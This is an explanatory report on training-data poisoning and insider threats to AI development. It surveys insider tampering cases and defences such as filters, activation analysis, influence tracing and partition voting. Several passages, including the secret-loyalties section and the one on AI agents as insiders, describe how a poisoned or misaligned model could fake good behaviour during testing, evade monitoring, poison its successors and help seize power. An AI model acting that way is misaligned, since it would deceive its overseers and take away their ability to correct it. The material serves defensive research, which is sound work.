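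The comparison's other weakness is collusion. Two accomplices can spoil at most two of the ten groups, which would barely move the median score. But if the developer assigns workers to groups at random, ten accomplices would reach six or seven groups on average. The comparison works best when the developer puts people who might know each other in the same group, for instance by giving each vendor its own group.

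### AI judges

Developers can also replace the raters with a language model that compares answers according to written instructions. This removes the risk that raters will rent out second accounts or take money from someone with an interest in the labels. But the model labels the whole dataset, so a fault in it can affect every comparison, whereas one rater among 1,000 affects about a thousandth of them.

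The developer then has to trust whoever trained the judge, the data it learned from and the people who can edit its instructions. If the judge has a backdoor, spot checks will probably miss it. If the trigger occurs in one request in 10,000 and people check 500 of the judge's decisions, the chance that any of the 500 contains the trigger is about 5%. A second judge from another company helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. The panel of nine AI judges that was about as useful as two independent ones suggests that judges often make the same mistakes.

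An AI judge may be more useful for checking human raters than for replacing them, because an attacker would have to corrupt both the rater and the judge. If the two agreed 73% of the time, a dataset of 42,500 comparisons would leave about 11,500 disagreements for a trusted person to settle. At two minutes each, that would take nearly ten weeks of full-time work, and that person would decide more than a quarter of the labels.

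## What can an insider do that a crowd worker cannot?

An insider may write the gold questions, run the software that combines the labels or choose the AI judge. A crowd worker can only guess at these checks.

### Where the usual assumptions fail

Gold questions work only if the worker can't tell them from ordinary tasks. An employee who can open the answer key avoids them all.

Knowing how a filter works helps an attacker in the same way, as it helped the simulated spammers in the old Weibo experiment. It helps even an attacker who never touches the company's data. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 in which Chinese spies steal engineers' logins at an AI company and work out how its filters select data. The spies then fill public code repositories with poisoned data that passes the filters, and the company collects it along with everything else.

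An insider can also change labels after they have been checked, which a crowd worker usually cannot do. If the toll operator checks its labels on Monday and starts training on Thursday, an engineer with write access can change them on Wednesday, and Monday's check will not catch the change.

A provenance record has a similar gap, because it covers only the changes that pass through the system that writes it. An insider may be able to add a file that the record doesn't list, or change the program that loads the data. The altered program could change the labels as it loads them for training while the stored file stayed correct, so an auditor who examined only the file would find nothing.

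Investigators also need evidence the suspect could not have altered. Crowd workers can't change the record of their answers and timestamps on the platform's servers. An administrator may be able to delete log entries, or restore the clean data after training so that the files no longer contain the poisoned data but the model still has the backdoor.

The last advantage is trust. Requesters expect some crowd workers to cheat, but when a training run fails, engineers usually suspect a bug or a faulty chip before they suspect a colleague. Trust also increases with rank. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), a forum post, argues that senior executives and technical leads are unusually well placed to tamper with a model because they can bypass security and monitoring requirements.

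Few insiders have all of these advantages. A contractor who writes example answers may have none of them, and in a well-run company the engineer who can edit the data can't edit the logs. Insiders also have more to lose. A banned crowd worker can rent another account, but an employer knows who its engineers are and can sue them or call the police.

### Other ways to tamper with a model

An insider who wants to corrupt an AI system doesn't have to poison its training data. There are at least three alternatives:

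- **Swapping the model:** replacing the weights that the company tested with different ones.
- **Changing its instructions:** editing the system prompt, the standing text that a chatbot receives before each conversation.
- **Sabotaging the code:** altering the programs that train or run the model.

If someone replaces the model or edits its instructions after testing, the company can detect the change by comparing the system in use with the one it tested. That comparison doesn't reveal poisoned training data, because the model was already poisoned when the company tested it. The poisoned data can also affect models released after the insider loses access. For example, an engineer who alters a dataset in March and resigns in April may still affect a model released in September.

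Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into two kinds by aim instead of method, and data poisoning can be used for either. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable, which ordinary performance tests are fairly likely to reveal. In model subversion, the attacker makes the model serve their own goals.

An insider can also attack the systems that guard the main model, such as safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous requests. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that an insider who can edit a classifier's training data could probably weaken it without testers noticing.

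### What insiders have actually done

The best-known case happened in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August. In October, after a report had spread on WeChat, it confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). The company called rumours of 8,000 affected chips and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated. Huxiu's commentary on the case, *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), describes a November 2024 internal notice in which ByteDance accused Tian of writing and altering code to attack training tasks in June and July because he was unhappy about how his team shared its resources.

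ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on the ruling. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

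In a podcast that month, Tian said that another intern had been taking computing time from colleagues and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He said he therefore had a chatbot write a program to stall or stop that intern's jobs, and used it about five times in ten days. He admits breaking the rules, but denies poisoning anything or touching anyone else's experiments.

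On the day the podcast came out, five former colleagues published a much more serious account under their own names. They allege that the tampering began in March 2024, three months before the period in ByteDance's notice, and that it damaged two projects. They say Tian altered the training code so that the model got worse instead of better, hid abnormal values from the logs and made faulty runs impossible to replay. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which is based mainly on their account, adds that some of the scripts imitated hardware faults and disguised when files had changed. Huxiu warns that these are one side's statements and that Tian had not yet responded publicly. iFeng checked the backgrounds of some of the witnesses, which makes the document more likely to be authentic but doesn't prove its claims.

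ByteDance's notice describes tampering with code, though Chinese media call the case "poisoning". The allegation closest to data poisoning is that Tian added noise to the weights of a text encoder, a separate model that turned captions into numbers for training. This would have corrupted what the main model learned from. The former colleagues also accuse him of leaving a backdoor on a shared drive, meaning a way to send commands to the computers remotely rather than a hidden behaviour in a model.

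If the former colleagues are right, a team of specialists took more than four months to catch someone whose attacks were making their experiments fail. They would have had less reason to look for a backdoor in the model, because a backdoor lets training proceed normally.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑*, describe a Beijing engineer surnamed Wang who was convicted of a crime for deleting data, not poisoning it. His department had moved to new servers, and the company had told staff that they no longer had permission to use the old ones, but Wang's login still worked. In September 2024 he ran a command on the old servers that deleted another department's files, including AI models and their training data. The command ran for more than 17 hours before staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. The deletion affected about 89 terabytes, and the company needed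 nearly 20 days to recover most of the data.

Wang said he thought the servers were abandoned. Prosecutors argued from his chat messages that he was secretly using the company's computers to train models for an outsider and wanted to free up space. He received five years and ten months in prison and had to pay about 204,000 yuan in damages. The court rejected his appeal on 26 June 2026, according to ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026).

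There is very little public evidence of insider attacks, and no company or court seems to have confirmed that an insider planted a backdoor in a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a real case of poisoning from 2025, but the attacker was an outsider. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later helped users get round the safety training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

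The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that insiders rarely try. Deleted files and failed training runs are hard to miss, so sabotage is more likely than a backdoor to be discovered. Companies also have little reason to publicise what they find. ByteDance issued its statement about two months after the dismissal, when the story was already circulating.

### The worry about secret loyalties

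Some researchers fear a much more ambitious attack, in which an insider makes a model covertly serve one person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls this a secret loyalty, and calls the person or group the model serves its principal. The principal could be a government, a company executive or another powerful actor.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes loyalties by when they become active and by what the model then does. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects, since a fixed trigger switches on a fixed behaviour. The broadest loyalty would have no trigger. The model would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose for itself how to help its principal.

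Tom Davidson sets out how this could lead to disaster in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from January that describes itself as rough. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An attacker poisons a model's training data to give it a hidden goal, such as advancing one person's interests.
2. The company's tests fail to reveal the goal, and the company puts the model to work.
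3. AI systems come to do almost all of the company's AI research, so the disloyal model helps to build its successors.
4. It tampers with their training so that they have the same loyalty.
5. All of the company's AI systems, by now far more capable than people, share the loyalty and seize power for the principal.

In a second version, the loyalty stays dormant until a password appears in the model's input. An insider slips the password into the company's code or system prompt, and copies of the model pass it on to one another. In a third version, the password only removes the model's safety training, and the insider uses the obedient model to plant a loyalty in later models. Davidson considers this version much less worrying, but thinks it may be harder to defend against.

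The evidence for the first premise is good for narrow loyalties and weak for broad ones. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow loyalties into small open models, but these are far from a model that strategically pursues a person's interests. According to the forum discussion *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, the hard part is instilling a lasting disposition to pursue those interests through training data alone, which may take many more poisoned examples. Experiments on simpler backdoors are consistent with this, since making agents run an attacker's program took far more poisoned documents than making models produce gibberish.

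A planted goal might also spread to behaviour the attacker doesn't want to change. The forum post on secretly loyal AIs describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on insecure computer code, and the models began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. If an attacker wanted a model to favour North Korea quietly, and it started praising dictators in general, somebody would notice. According to the post, the secret loyalties researchers have trained so far didn't spread like this. But those loyalties were narrow, so they are weak evidence about a goal that is active all the time.

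Kwon and colleagues also mention Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, people found that it looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. The episode gives a reasonable idea of what a hidden loyalty might look like in a released product, but it isn't evidence that anyone has planted one.

On the second premise, Davidson himself thought in January 2026 that tests of a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty. Four months later, the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger studied mostly escaped such tests. The two can be reconciled, because a model that is always scheming gives testers many more chances to notice than one that misbehaves only under particular conditions. Lamerton and Roger could still find the poison reliably by monitoring the training data, but an insider who can change data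 without leaving a record might prevent a defender from doing the same.

The third premise was not true when Davidson wrote. He believes these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, which would require systems much more capable than those of early 2026. This is a serious objection to treating secret loyalties as an immediate danger, but not to preparing for them. Davidson argues for starting now because defenders need time to develop methods and companies may need years to build systems that record all their training data. According to the forum post, the risk will become serious "probably within a few years".

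The fourth premise is that the loyalty survives. If an attacker plants it nine months into a year of training, the remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it. According to the post, the attacker would therefore also have to train the model to preserve the loyalty, for instance by faking good behaviour when it suspects that testers are trying to remove the loyalty. Planting it at the very end would not solve the problem, because companies keep training their models after release. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived ordinary post-training almost intact, but it was a fixed behaviour with a trigger, not a goal that the model had to protect.

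The fifth premise depends partly on other companies. An attacker who has corrupted one company's models has probably not corrupted its competitors', so a government could have models from several companies check one another's work. This stops working if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which is more likely than not, according to the post.

### Would an attacker bother with poison?

Davidson raises another objection to his own scenario, that replacing a widely used model with a disloyal copy or giving it secret instructions could be much easier than poisoning it. He suspects that leading AI companies don't yet reliably prevent either. If he is right, a sensible insider would not spend months on poisoned data, and a company that looks for poisoned data while leaving the finished model unguarded has its priorities wrong. The objection gets weaker as companies protect the finished model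 better, because poisoning then becomes one of the few attacks left.

The forum post gives several reasons to think that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than a model that develops bad goals on its own. One is that the number of plausible principals is limited. The post counts about 25 important ones, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials in a few governments, and between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. Testers could test each name on such a list. This would work best against a broad loyalty, because testers could try the right name and still miss a loyalty that is active only under a narrow condition.

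The post also argues that an attacker would probably need an AI research assistant to plant a loyalty, and would have to tell it what to do in plain language. A company could therefore look for the attack in its staff's conversations with AI models. This is a clever way to catch an ordinary researcher, but it may not catch executives, who are the greatest concern according to the post because they can bypass monitoring.

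### When the insider is an AI agent

An AI agent could also poison training data without a human directing it. An agent that does engineering work at an AI company could have many of the advantages described above. It may have helped write the data filters, it may have permission to change files after they have been checked, and colleagues who rely on its work may no longer read everything it produces. It could also be preparing the training data for its own successor.

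Anthropic's risk reports list poisoning the training data of future models as one of the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Overall, the company judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Models are becoming more capable, so the main reason for the low estimate is likely to weaken, which makes METR's agreement less reassuring than a reviewer's agreement would normally be.

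In principle, a company can watch an agent much more closely than it can watch an employee. It can record every command, read the agent's written reasoning and give it no private way to communicate. The forum post compares this to a human spy who has to work while a team reads their brain activity. The protection depends on how well the company monitors the agent. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

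Catching an agent also solves less than catching a person. A company that identifies a dishonest engineer can dismiss them, remove what they changed and train the model again. But if ordinary training gave an agent its motive to tamper, the next model may develop the same motive, even if the company removes every poisoned example.

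## Can poisoned examples be found in the data before training?

Developers search for poisoned examples with filters, programs that check every example in a dataset and flag the suspicious ones, because reading a random sample takes weeks and misses most of the poison.

A developer can look for poisoned examples before any training by counting unusual words or having a language model read each example. The developer can also search for odd patterns in a model's internal activity or trace a bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it, but these methods usually need a model that has already learned from the suspect data. The developer then has to train once to find the poison and again to get a clean model.

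### Counting words

The cheapest filter compares word frequencies:

1. Count how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset.
2. Count how often it occurs in a reference dataset that the developer trusts.
3. Divide the suspect count by the reference count, treating a reference count of zero as one.
4. Flag every example that contains a word with an unusually high ratio.

Suppose the two datasets are the same size. If "truck" occurs 12,000 times in the suspect data and 11,000 times in the reference data, its ratio is 1.1. An invented trigger word that occurs in 250 poisoned examples and nowhere in the reference data has a ratio of 250. The name of a product released after the reference data was collected has the same ratio if 250 clean examples mention it. A trigger made of ordinary words may hardly change the word counts, and flipping a label doesn't change them at all.

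### A language model as the reader

A language model can instead filter examples by their meaning. Draganov and colleagues tested two versions of this filter, which they call an LLM judge. In the uninformed version, the judge read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and removed every example that matched one. In the informed version, the researchers told the judge exactly what the attack was. They also tested an uninformed version of word counts, which used ordinary reference data, and an informed version, which used a clean copy of the poisoned dataset.

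They first ran the filters on attacks from earlier research to check that the filters worked at all. Each table cell gives the share of poisoned examples found, then the share of clean ones wrongly flagged.

| Dataset | Filter told about the attack? | Word counts | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | No | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |
| Examples that give a model Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
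| Examples about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Two sets with answers in a hidden code | Yes | Not tested | 100% / 0% |
| Clean data | No | – / 3.6% | – / 7.8% |

The judge found all the poison in every set. Word counts found none in the set about Israeli dishes, presumably because the words weren't unusual. The judge's results are excellent against conspicuous poison, but in most of the tests it was told what to look for, and a real defender seldom knows that. Without that information, it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag 780,000 examples in a clean dataset of 10 million.

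Judges also become less useful as poison gets rarer. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, rate 100 random conversations from each training set on a scale from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated 5 were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

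These samples are tiny, but precision seems to have fallen because there was less poison to find. The judge gave its top rating to two clean conversations each time, so false positives didn't increase. If each sample contained its expected share of poison, the judge caught between a third and a half of it.

Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest poisoning rate, one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when a third of the flagged examples are poisoned. But if 250 of 10 million examples were poisoned and the judge had the same error rates, it would flag about 100 poisoned examples and more than 200,000 clean ones.

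### Patterns in a model's internal activity

Each layer of a classifier turns a photograph into a list of numbers. The list from a late layer, called the photograph's representation, reflects the features that the classifier uses to choose a label. If the classifier has learned that a yellow sticker means "deer", the sticker should strongly affect those numbers.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter:

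1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all the examples with that label.
3. Subtract their average from each one and stack the results as the rows of a table, the centred feature matrix.
4. Find the direction in which the rows vary most, which mathematicians call the top singular vector.
5. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
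6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

If r is an example's representation, r̄ the average and v the top singular vector, the score is

score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, one for brightness and one for stickers. Of 1,000 photographs labelled "deer", 50 show trucks with stickers. The sticker number is 10 for these trucks and 0 for the real deer, so its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 4.75. If brightness has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to stickers, the top singular vector points along the sticker axis. Each truck scores about 90 and each deer 0.25, so the filter separates them perfectly.

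With one disguised truck among the 1,000 photographs, the variance of the sticker number is only 0.1. The top singular vector now points along brightness, so the filter removes the brightest and darkest photographs. The truck's sticker number is as extreme as before, but it doesn't affect the score.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is a limit on the variance within each group and ε is the share of examples with that label that are poisoned. If 5% are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and if 1% are poisoned, about 24σ. The method may work with less separation, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Poisoning 1% of the data can be enough for an attack to work. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the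 method to models that process computer code, every attack tested succeeded completely, even at that rate.

In the original tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. The filter removed all the poison in nine of the 16 main experiments. In the worst case, it left 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but retraining reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The rate for a classifier trained on clean data was 1.2%. The same calculation on the raw pixels didn't find the poison.

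The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, because the filter removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it removes 3,750 pictures across CIFAR-10's ten classes to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. The attackers in these tests changed both the picture and the label. A crowd worker who only flips labels may have no pictures that contain the trigger, so the tests don't show whether the filter would catch that worker.

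Activation clustering uses the same kind of numbers but sorts the examples into groups. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, include malicious crowd workers and data curators among the possible attackers. Their method takes the activity of the classifier's last hidden layer for each example, compresses it to ten numbers and splits the examples in each class into two clusters. In a deer class that contains trucks with stickers labelled as deer, the classifier should respond to deer features in the clean photographs and to the truck and sticker in the poisoned ones, so the two kinds should end up in different clusters.

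The method always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to decide:

- **Retraining:** train a new classifier without the suspect cluster and have it label that cluster. If it calls most of the supposed deer "truck", they are probably poison.
- **Size:** compare the two clusters. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.
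- **Fit:** calculate how clearly the clusters separate. Poisoned classes usually separated more clearly, but some scored no higher than clean ones.

Retraining worked best, though it requires another training run. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of the raw images. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and film reviews.

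However, poison made up at least 10% of the targeted class in all these tests. A few hundred poisoned examples among millions would hardly form their own cluster, so the method would probably split the clean examples along some natural difference instead. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers also defeat the method. For example, poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 pictures don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

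### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

If a developer has already seen a model misbehave, it can ask which training examples were responsible. The most direct way is to remove one example, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for millions of examples would take millions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as an answer that leaks a password.
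2. Calculate its gradient, which describes how its loss changes as each weight changes.
3. Calculate the gradient of each training example in the same way.
4. Score each example by how closely its gradient matches that of the output, after correcting for how the weights interact.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula. With g for the gradients and H for the correction, called the Hessian, it is

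influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Removing an example with a high positive score should raise the loss on the output, making the model less likely to produce it. For a large language model, the Hessian is too big to invert, so researchers approximate it. The simplest approximation leaves out the Hessian and only checks whether the two gradients point in the same direction.

Step 1 is the main drawback for a defender. As Tran and colleagues point out, a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on ordinary inputs, so the defender has nothing to trace until somebody finds the trigger. Influence estimates are therefore more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for screening data.

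Even then, the estimates can mislead. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them by removing all the sentences that taught a model a particular grammatical rule or fact, then training a second model to confirm that it didn't learn the same thing without them. They then checked whether three versions of the method could pick out those sentences from training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. On average the top-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the rule or fact. In earlier work they cite, documents supporting a fact were ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases, and another version of the method was worse than keyword search at finding them.

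*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly predicted what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. A developer that removes the most influential examples, much as Fang and colleagues removed the most influential crowd workers, should therefore retrain and check whether the behaviour is gone.

A high score is poor evidence against a person. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) trains models on 5,000 examples, including 500 that are harmful poison and 500 harmless ones that contain the trigger. A method that scored both groups highly would implicate honest contributors who had used the trigger by chance. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about which data mattered.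 A saboteur who helps run the investigation could pick a method whose results implicate a colleague. A company can reduce this risk by choosing the method before anyone sees the results.

### Throwing out whatever the filter flags

Suppose 250 of a developer's 10 million examples are poisoned, and a filter has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
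|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 |
| Clean | about 100,000 | about 9,900,000 |

Only 0.2% of the flagged examples are poisoned, so a flag is no use as evidence against anyone. But the developer can discard everything the filter flagged without knowing which examples were poisoned. This removes 1% of the data and leaves 25 poisoned examples. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining failed with 100 poisoned examples.

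Whether 25 poisoned examples are few enough depends on the attack. At some settings, 20 were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. If the attacker had started with 1,000 poisoned examples instead of 250, the same filter would have left 100. A second filter with the same error rates would reduce 25 to two or three if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, but poisoned examples that look innocuous enough to pass one filter will often pass another.

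Losing 1% of the data usually matters little if the loss is random, but filters are designed to remove unusual examples. A toll operator that discards odd-looking photographs may lose most of its pictures of car transporters. An AI company that discards everything a judge flags as disturbing may lose the harmful requests it collected to teach its model to refuse.

Correcting the flagged examples avoids some of this loss. In a test on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned pictures their correct labels and continued training on those pictures alone. This removed the backdoor in 14 passes, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset. But this method works only if the defender can tell the poisoned examples from the false alarms and knows the right labels.

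### When the developer has to find the culprit

Removing the flagged examples is enough if the poison came from a web page that the developer won't collect again, but not if the person responsible still works on the data. A contractor can learn from which examples were removed and submit more poison, and an engineer may be able to change the filter itself.

To find the culprit, somebody first has to recognise a poisoned example. A person reading flagged examples in random order, at thirty seconds each, would reach the first poisoned one after about 440 on average, which takes less than four hours. Without the filter, they would have to read about 40,000, which takes more than eight working weeks. Both estimates assume that the reader recognises poison on sight.

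If the developer knows who wrote each example, it can also count flags per person. Suppose 2,000 contractors wrote 5,000 examples each, and one of them wrote all 250 poisoned ones. An honest contractor would get about 50 flags, and if false alarms were random, probably no honest contractor would get more than 80. The culprit would get about 270 and could therefore be identified, even though 99.8% of the filter's flags would be false alarms.

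In practice, false alarms depend partly on the kind of work a person does. A contractor who writes about poisons for a toxicology project may get hundreds of flags, so the developer should compare people who do similar work and read the flagged examples before accusing anyone. Counting flags per account also fails if the attacker spreads the poisoned examples over many accounts. With 50 accounts and five poisoned examples in each, every account would get about 54 flags instead of 50, a difference too small to notice.

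### Voting instead of searching

Draganov and colleagues found that some innocuous-looking poison survived every data filter that researchers tried on it. Developers therefore also need a defence that doesn't depend on recognising the poison.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, propose one that limits how much any example can do:

1. Split the training data into k parts that don't overlap, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
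2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all k models and use the answer with the most votes.

An added example goes into a single part, so it can affect only one of the k models and change at most one vote, even if it gives the attacker complete control of that model.

The size of the majority therefore shows how much poison the answer can withstand. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the guaranteed number is

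ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down. The number t is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner. If 38 of 50 models predict "truck", 12 predict "deer" and ties go to "truck", ρ is 13. Thirteen poisoned examples could at most produce a 25–25 tie, which "truck" still wins. This guarantee, which researchers call a certificate, covers any attack that adds or removes up to 13 examples, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong in a different part.

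*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of it. The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so a defender who wants a larger one has to split the data further. Levine and Feizi also developed a version for attackers who, like most crowd workers, can change labels but not pictures. There, every model learns from all the pictures without their labels, then from the labels in its own part. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The guarantee is the number of changes that the predictions for at least half the test pictures can withstand.

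| Number of models | Any change: accuracy | Any change: guarantee | Labels only: accuracy | Labels only: guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |

The defence is close to useless on this dataset against an attacker who can change anything. Its accuracy is more than 20 points below the 92–93% of ordinary classifiers, and it protects against only nine poisoned pictures. It is much better against label flipping. With 1,000 models, half the test pictures would get the same label whichever 392 training labels the attacker changed. An average crowd worker, who gives at most a few hundred answers, couldn't exceed that alone. The label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam reran changed 1,500 labels, far more than the guarantee covers, though an attack that exceeds the guarantee doesn't necessarily succeed.

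*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the method somewhat, getting larger certificates by using each example to train several models. Further gains may be limited. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

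### Voting by language models

A chatbot's answer is harder to protect than a label because each token depends on the ones before it, so an attacker who changes the first word may change the rest of the answer too. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models. They distinguish between guaranteeing that an answer won't change and guaranteeing that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer. The second guarantee is often more useful, since many different answers to a question are harmless.

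In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-weight model on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples to make the agent use a different tool. That is about as many as the pretraining backdoor needed, and close to the maximum that 500 models can guarantee. Together, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

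Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay without reducing the total amount of computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made it about six times faster, but lowered the guarantee to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

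The guarantees for preference data are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's public preference dataset among 20 models and calculated how much of an answer was guaranteed to stay the same despite poisoning. Plain voting guaranteed about six tokens on average against one poisoned comparison. Against nine, it guaranteed half a token or less, so often even the first token was not guaranteed.

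Voting still helped against a real attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons, far more than any guarantee from 20 models could cover, using a method from *PoisonBench* that makes models mention a chosen entity, such as a brand. Voting cut the attack's success rate from as high as 48.9% for a single model to 5.7%. One likely reason is that each poisoned model mentions the brand only some of the time, so a majority seldom does so at the same point in an answer. Voting would probably be less effective against a backdoor that worked every time, because more models would vote for the poisoned output.

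### One vote per worker

The usual rule for splitting the data spreads each person's work across all the parts. If a contractor's 250 poisoned examples are split randomly among 50 models, nearly every model gets some, so the certificate guarantees nothing. If the developer instead puts all of a contractor's examples in the same part, the contractor can change only one vote, however many examples they poison. A 38–12 majority would then withstand 13 dishonest contractors instead of 13 poisoned examples.

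Levine and Feizi's proof allows this if each example carries its author's identity and the splitting rule uses only that identity. They didn't test it, and it might reduce accuracy, because a model trained on a few people's work will pick up their habits and may get no examples of some kinds.

Fake accounts weaken the protection but don't remove it. Someone with ten accounts would reach about nine of the 50 parts, too few to overturn a 38–12 majority. Putting all the workers from one vendor in the same part would also limit the effect of collusion within that vendor, as it does when a developer compares reward models from different groups of raters.

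An insider is a bigger problem. An engineer who can edit the whole dataset can poison every part of it, and one who can change the recorded authors can spread one contractor's poisoned examples across all the parts.

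## Can records and access rules stop an insider?

To guard against an engineer who might quietly rewrite a dataset, a company needs access rules that limit what the engineer can change and records that show any changes the engineer makes. Access rules aren't enough on their own because someone must have access to the data to train a model.

### Who may change what

The basic rule is least access: each person and program gets only the permissions their current task requires. At the toll company, the engineer who trains the classifier could read the label file but not write to it. This would prevent the edit on Wednesday, between Monday's check and Thursday's training. Permissions also have to end when they are no longer needed. The Beijing engineer deleted another department's files through a login that his company had left open.

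Limiting people to the access their jobs require doesn't restrain those whose job is to change labels. A company can require two-person approval for their changes, so that each one takes effect only after a colleague agrees. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changing datasets and filters and for releasing new models.

How well two-person approval works depends on what the second person checks. Suppose an engineer falsifies 50 of the toll operator's 10,000 labels. A colleague who checks 20 random labels in the new file has about a 10% chance of seeing a false one. If the system instead lists the labels that differ from the old file, all 20 that the colleague checks will be false. The engineer also shouldn't get to choose the colleague, who might be a friend or someone who approves everything. If an AI agent proposes the change, a second copy of the same model is a poor approver, because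 a backdoor in that model could affect both copies.

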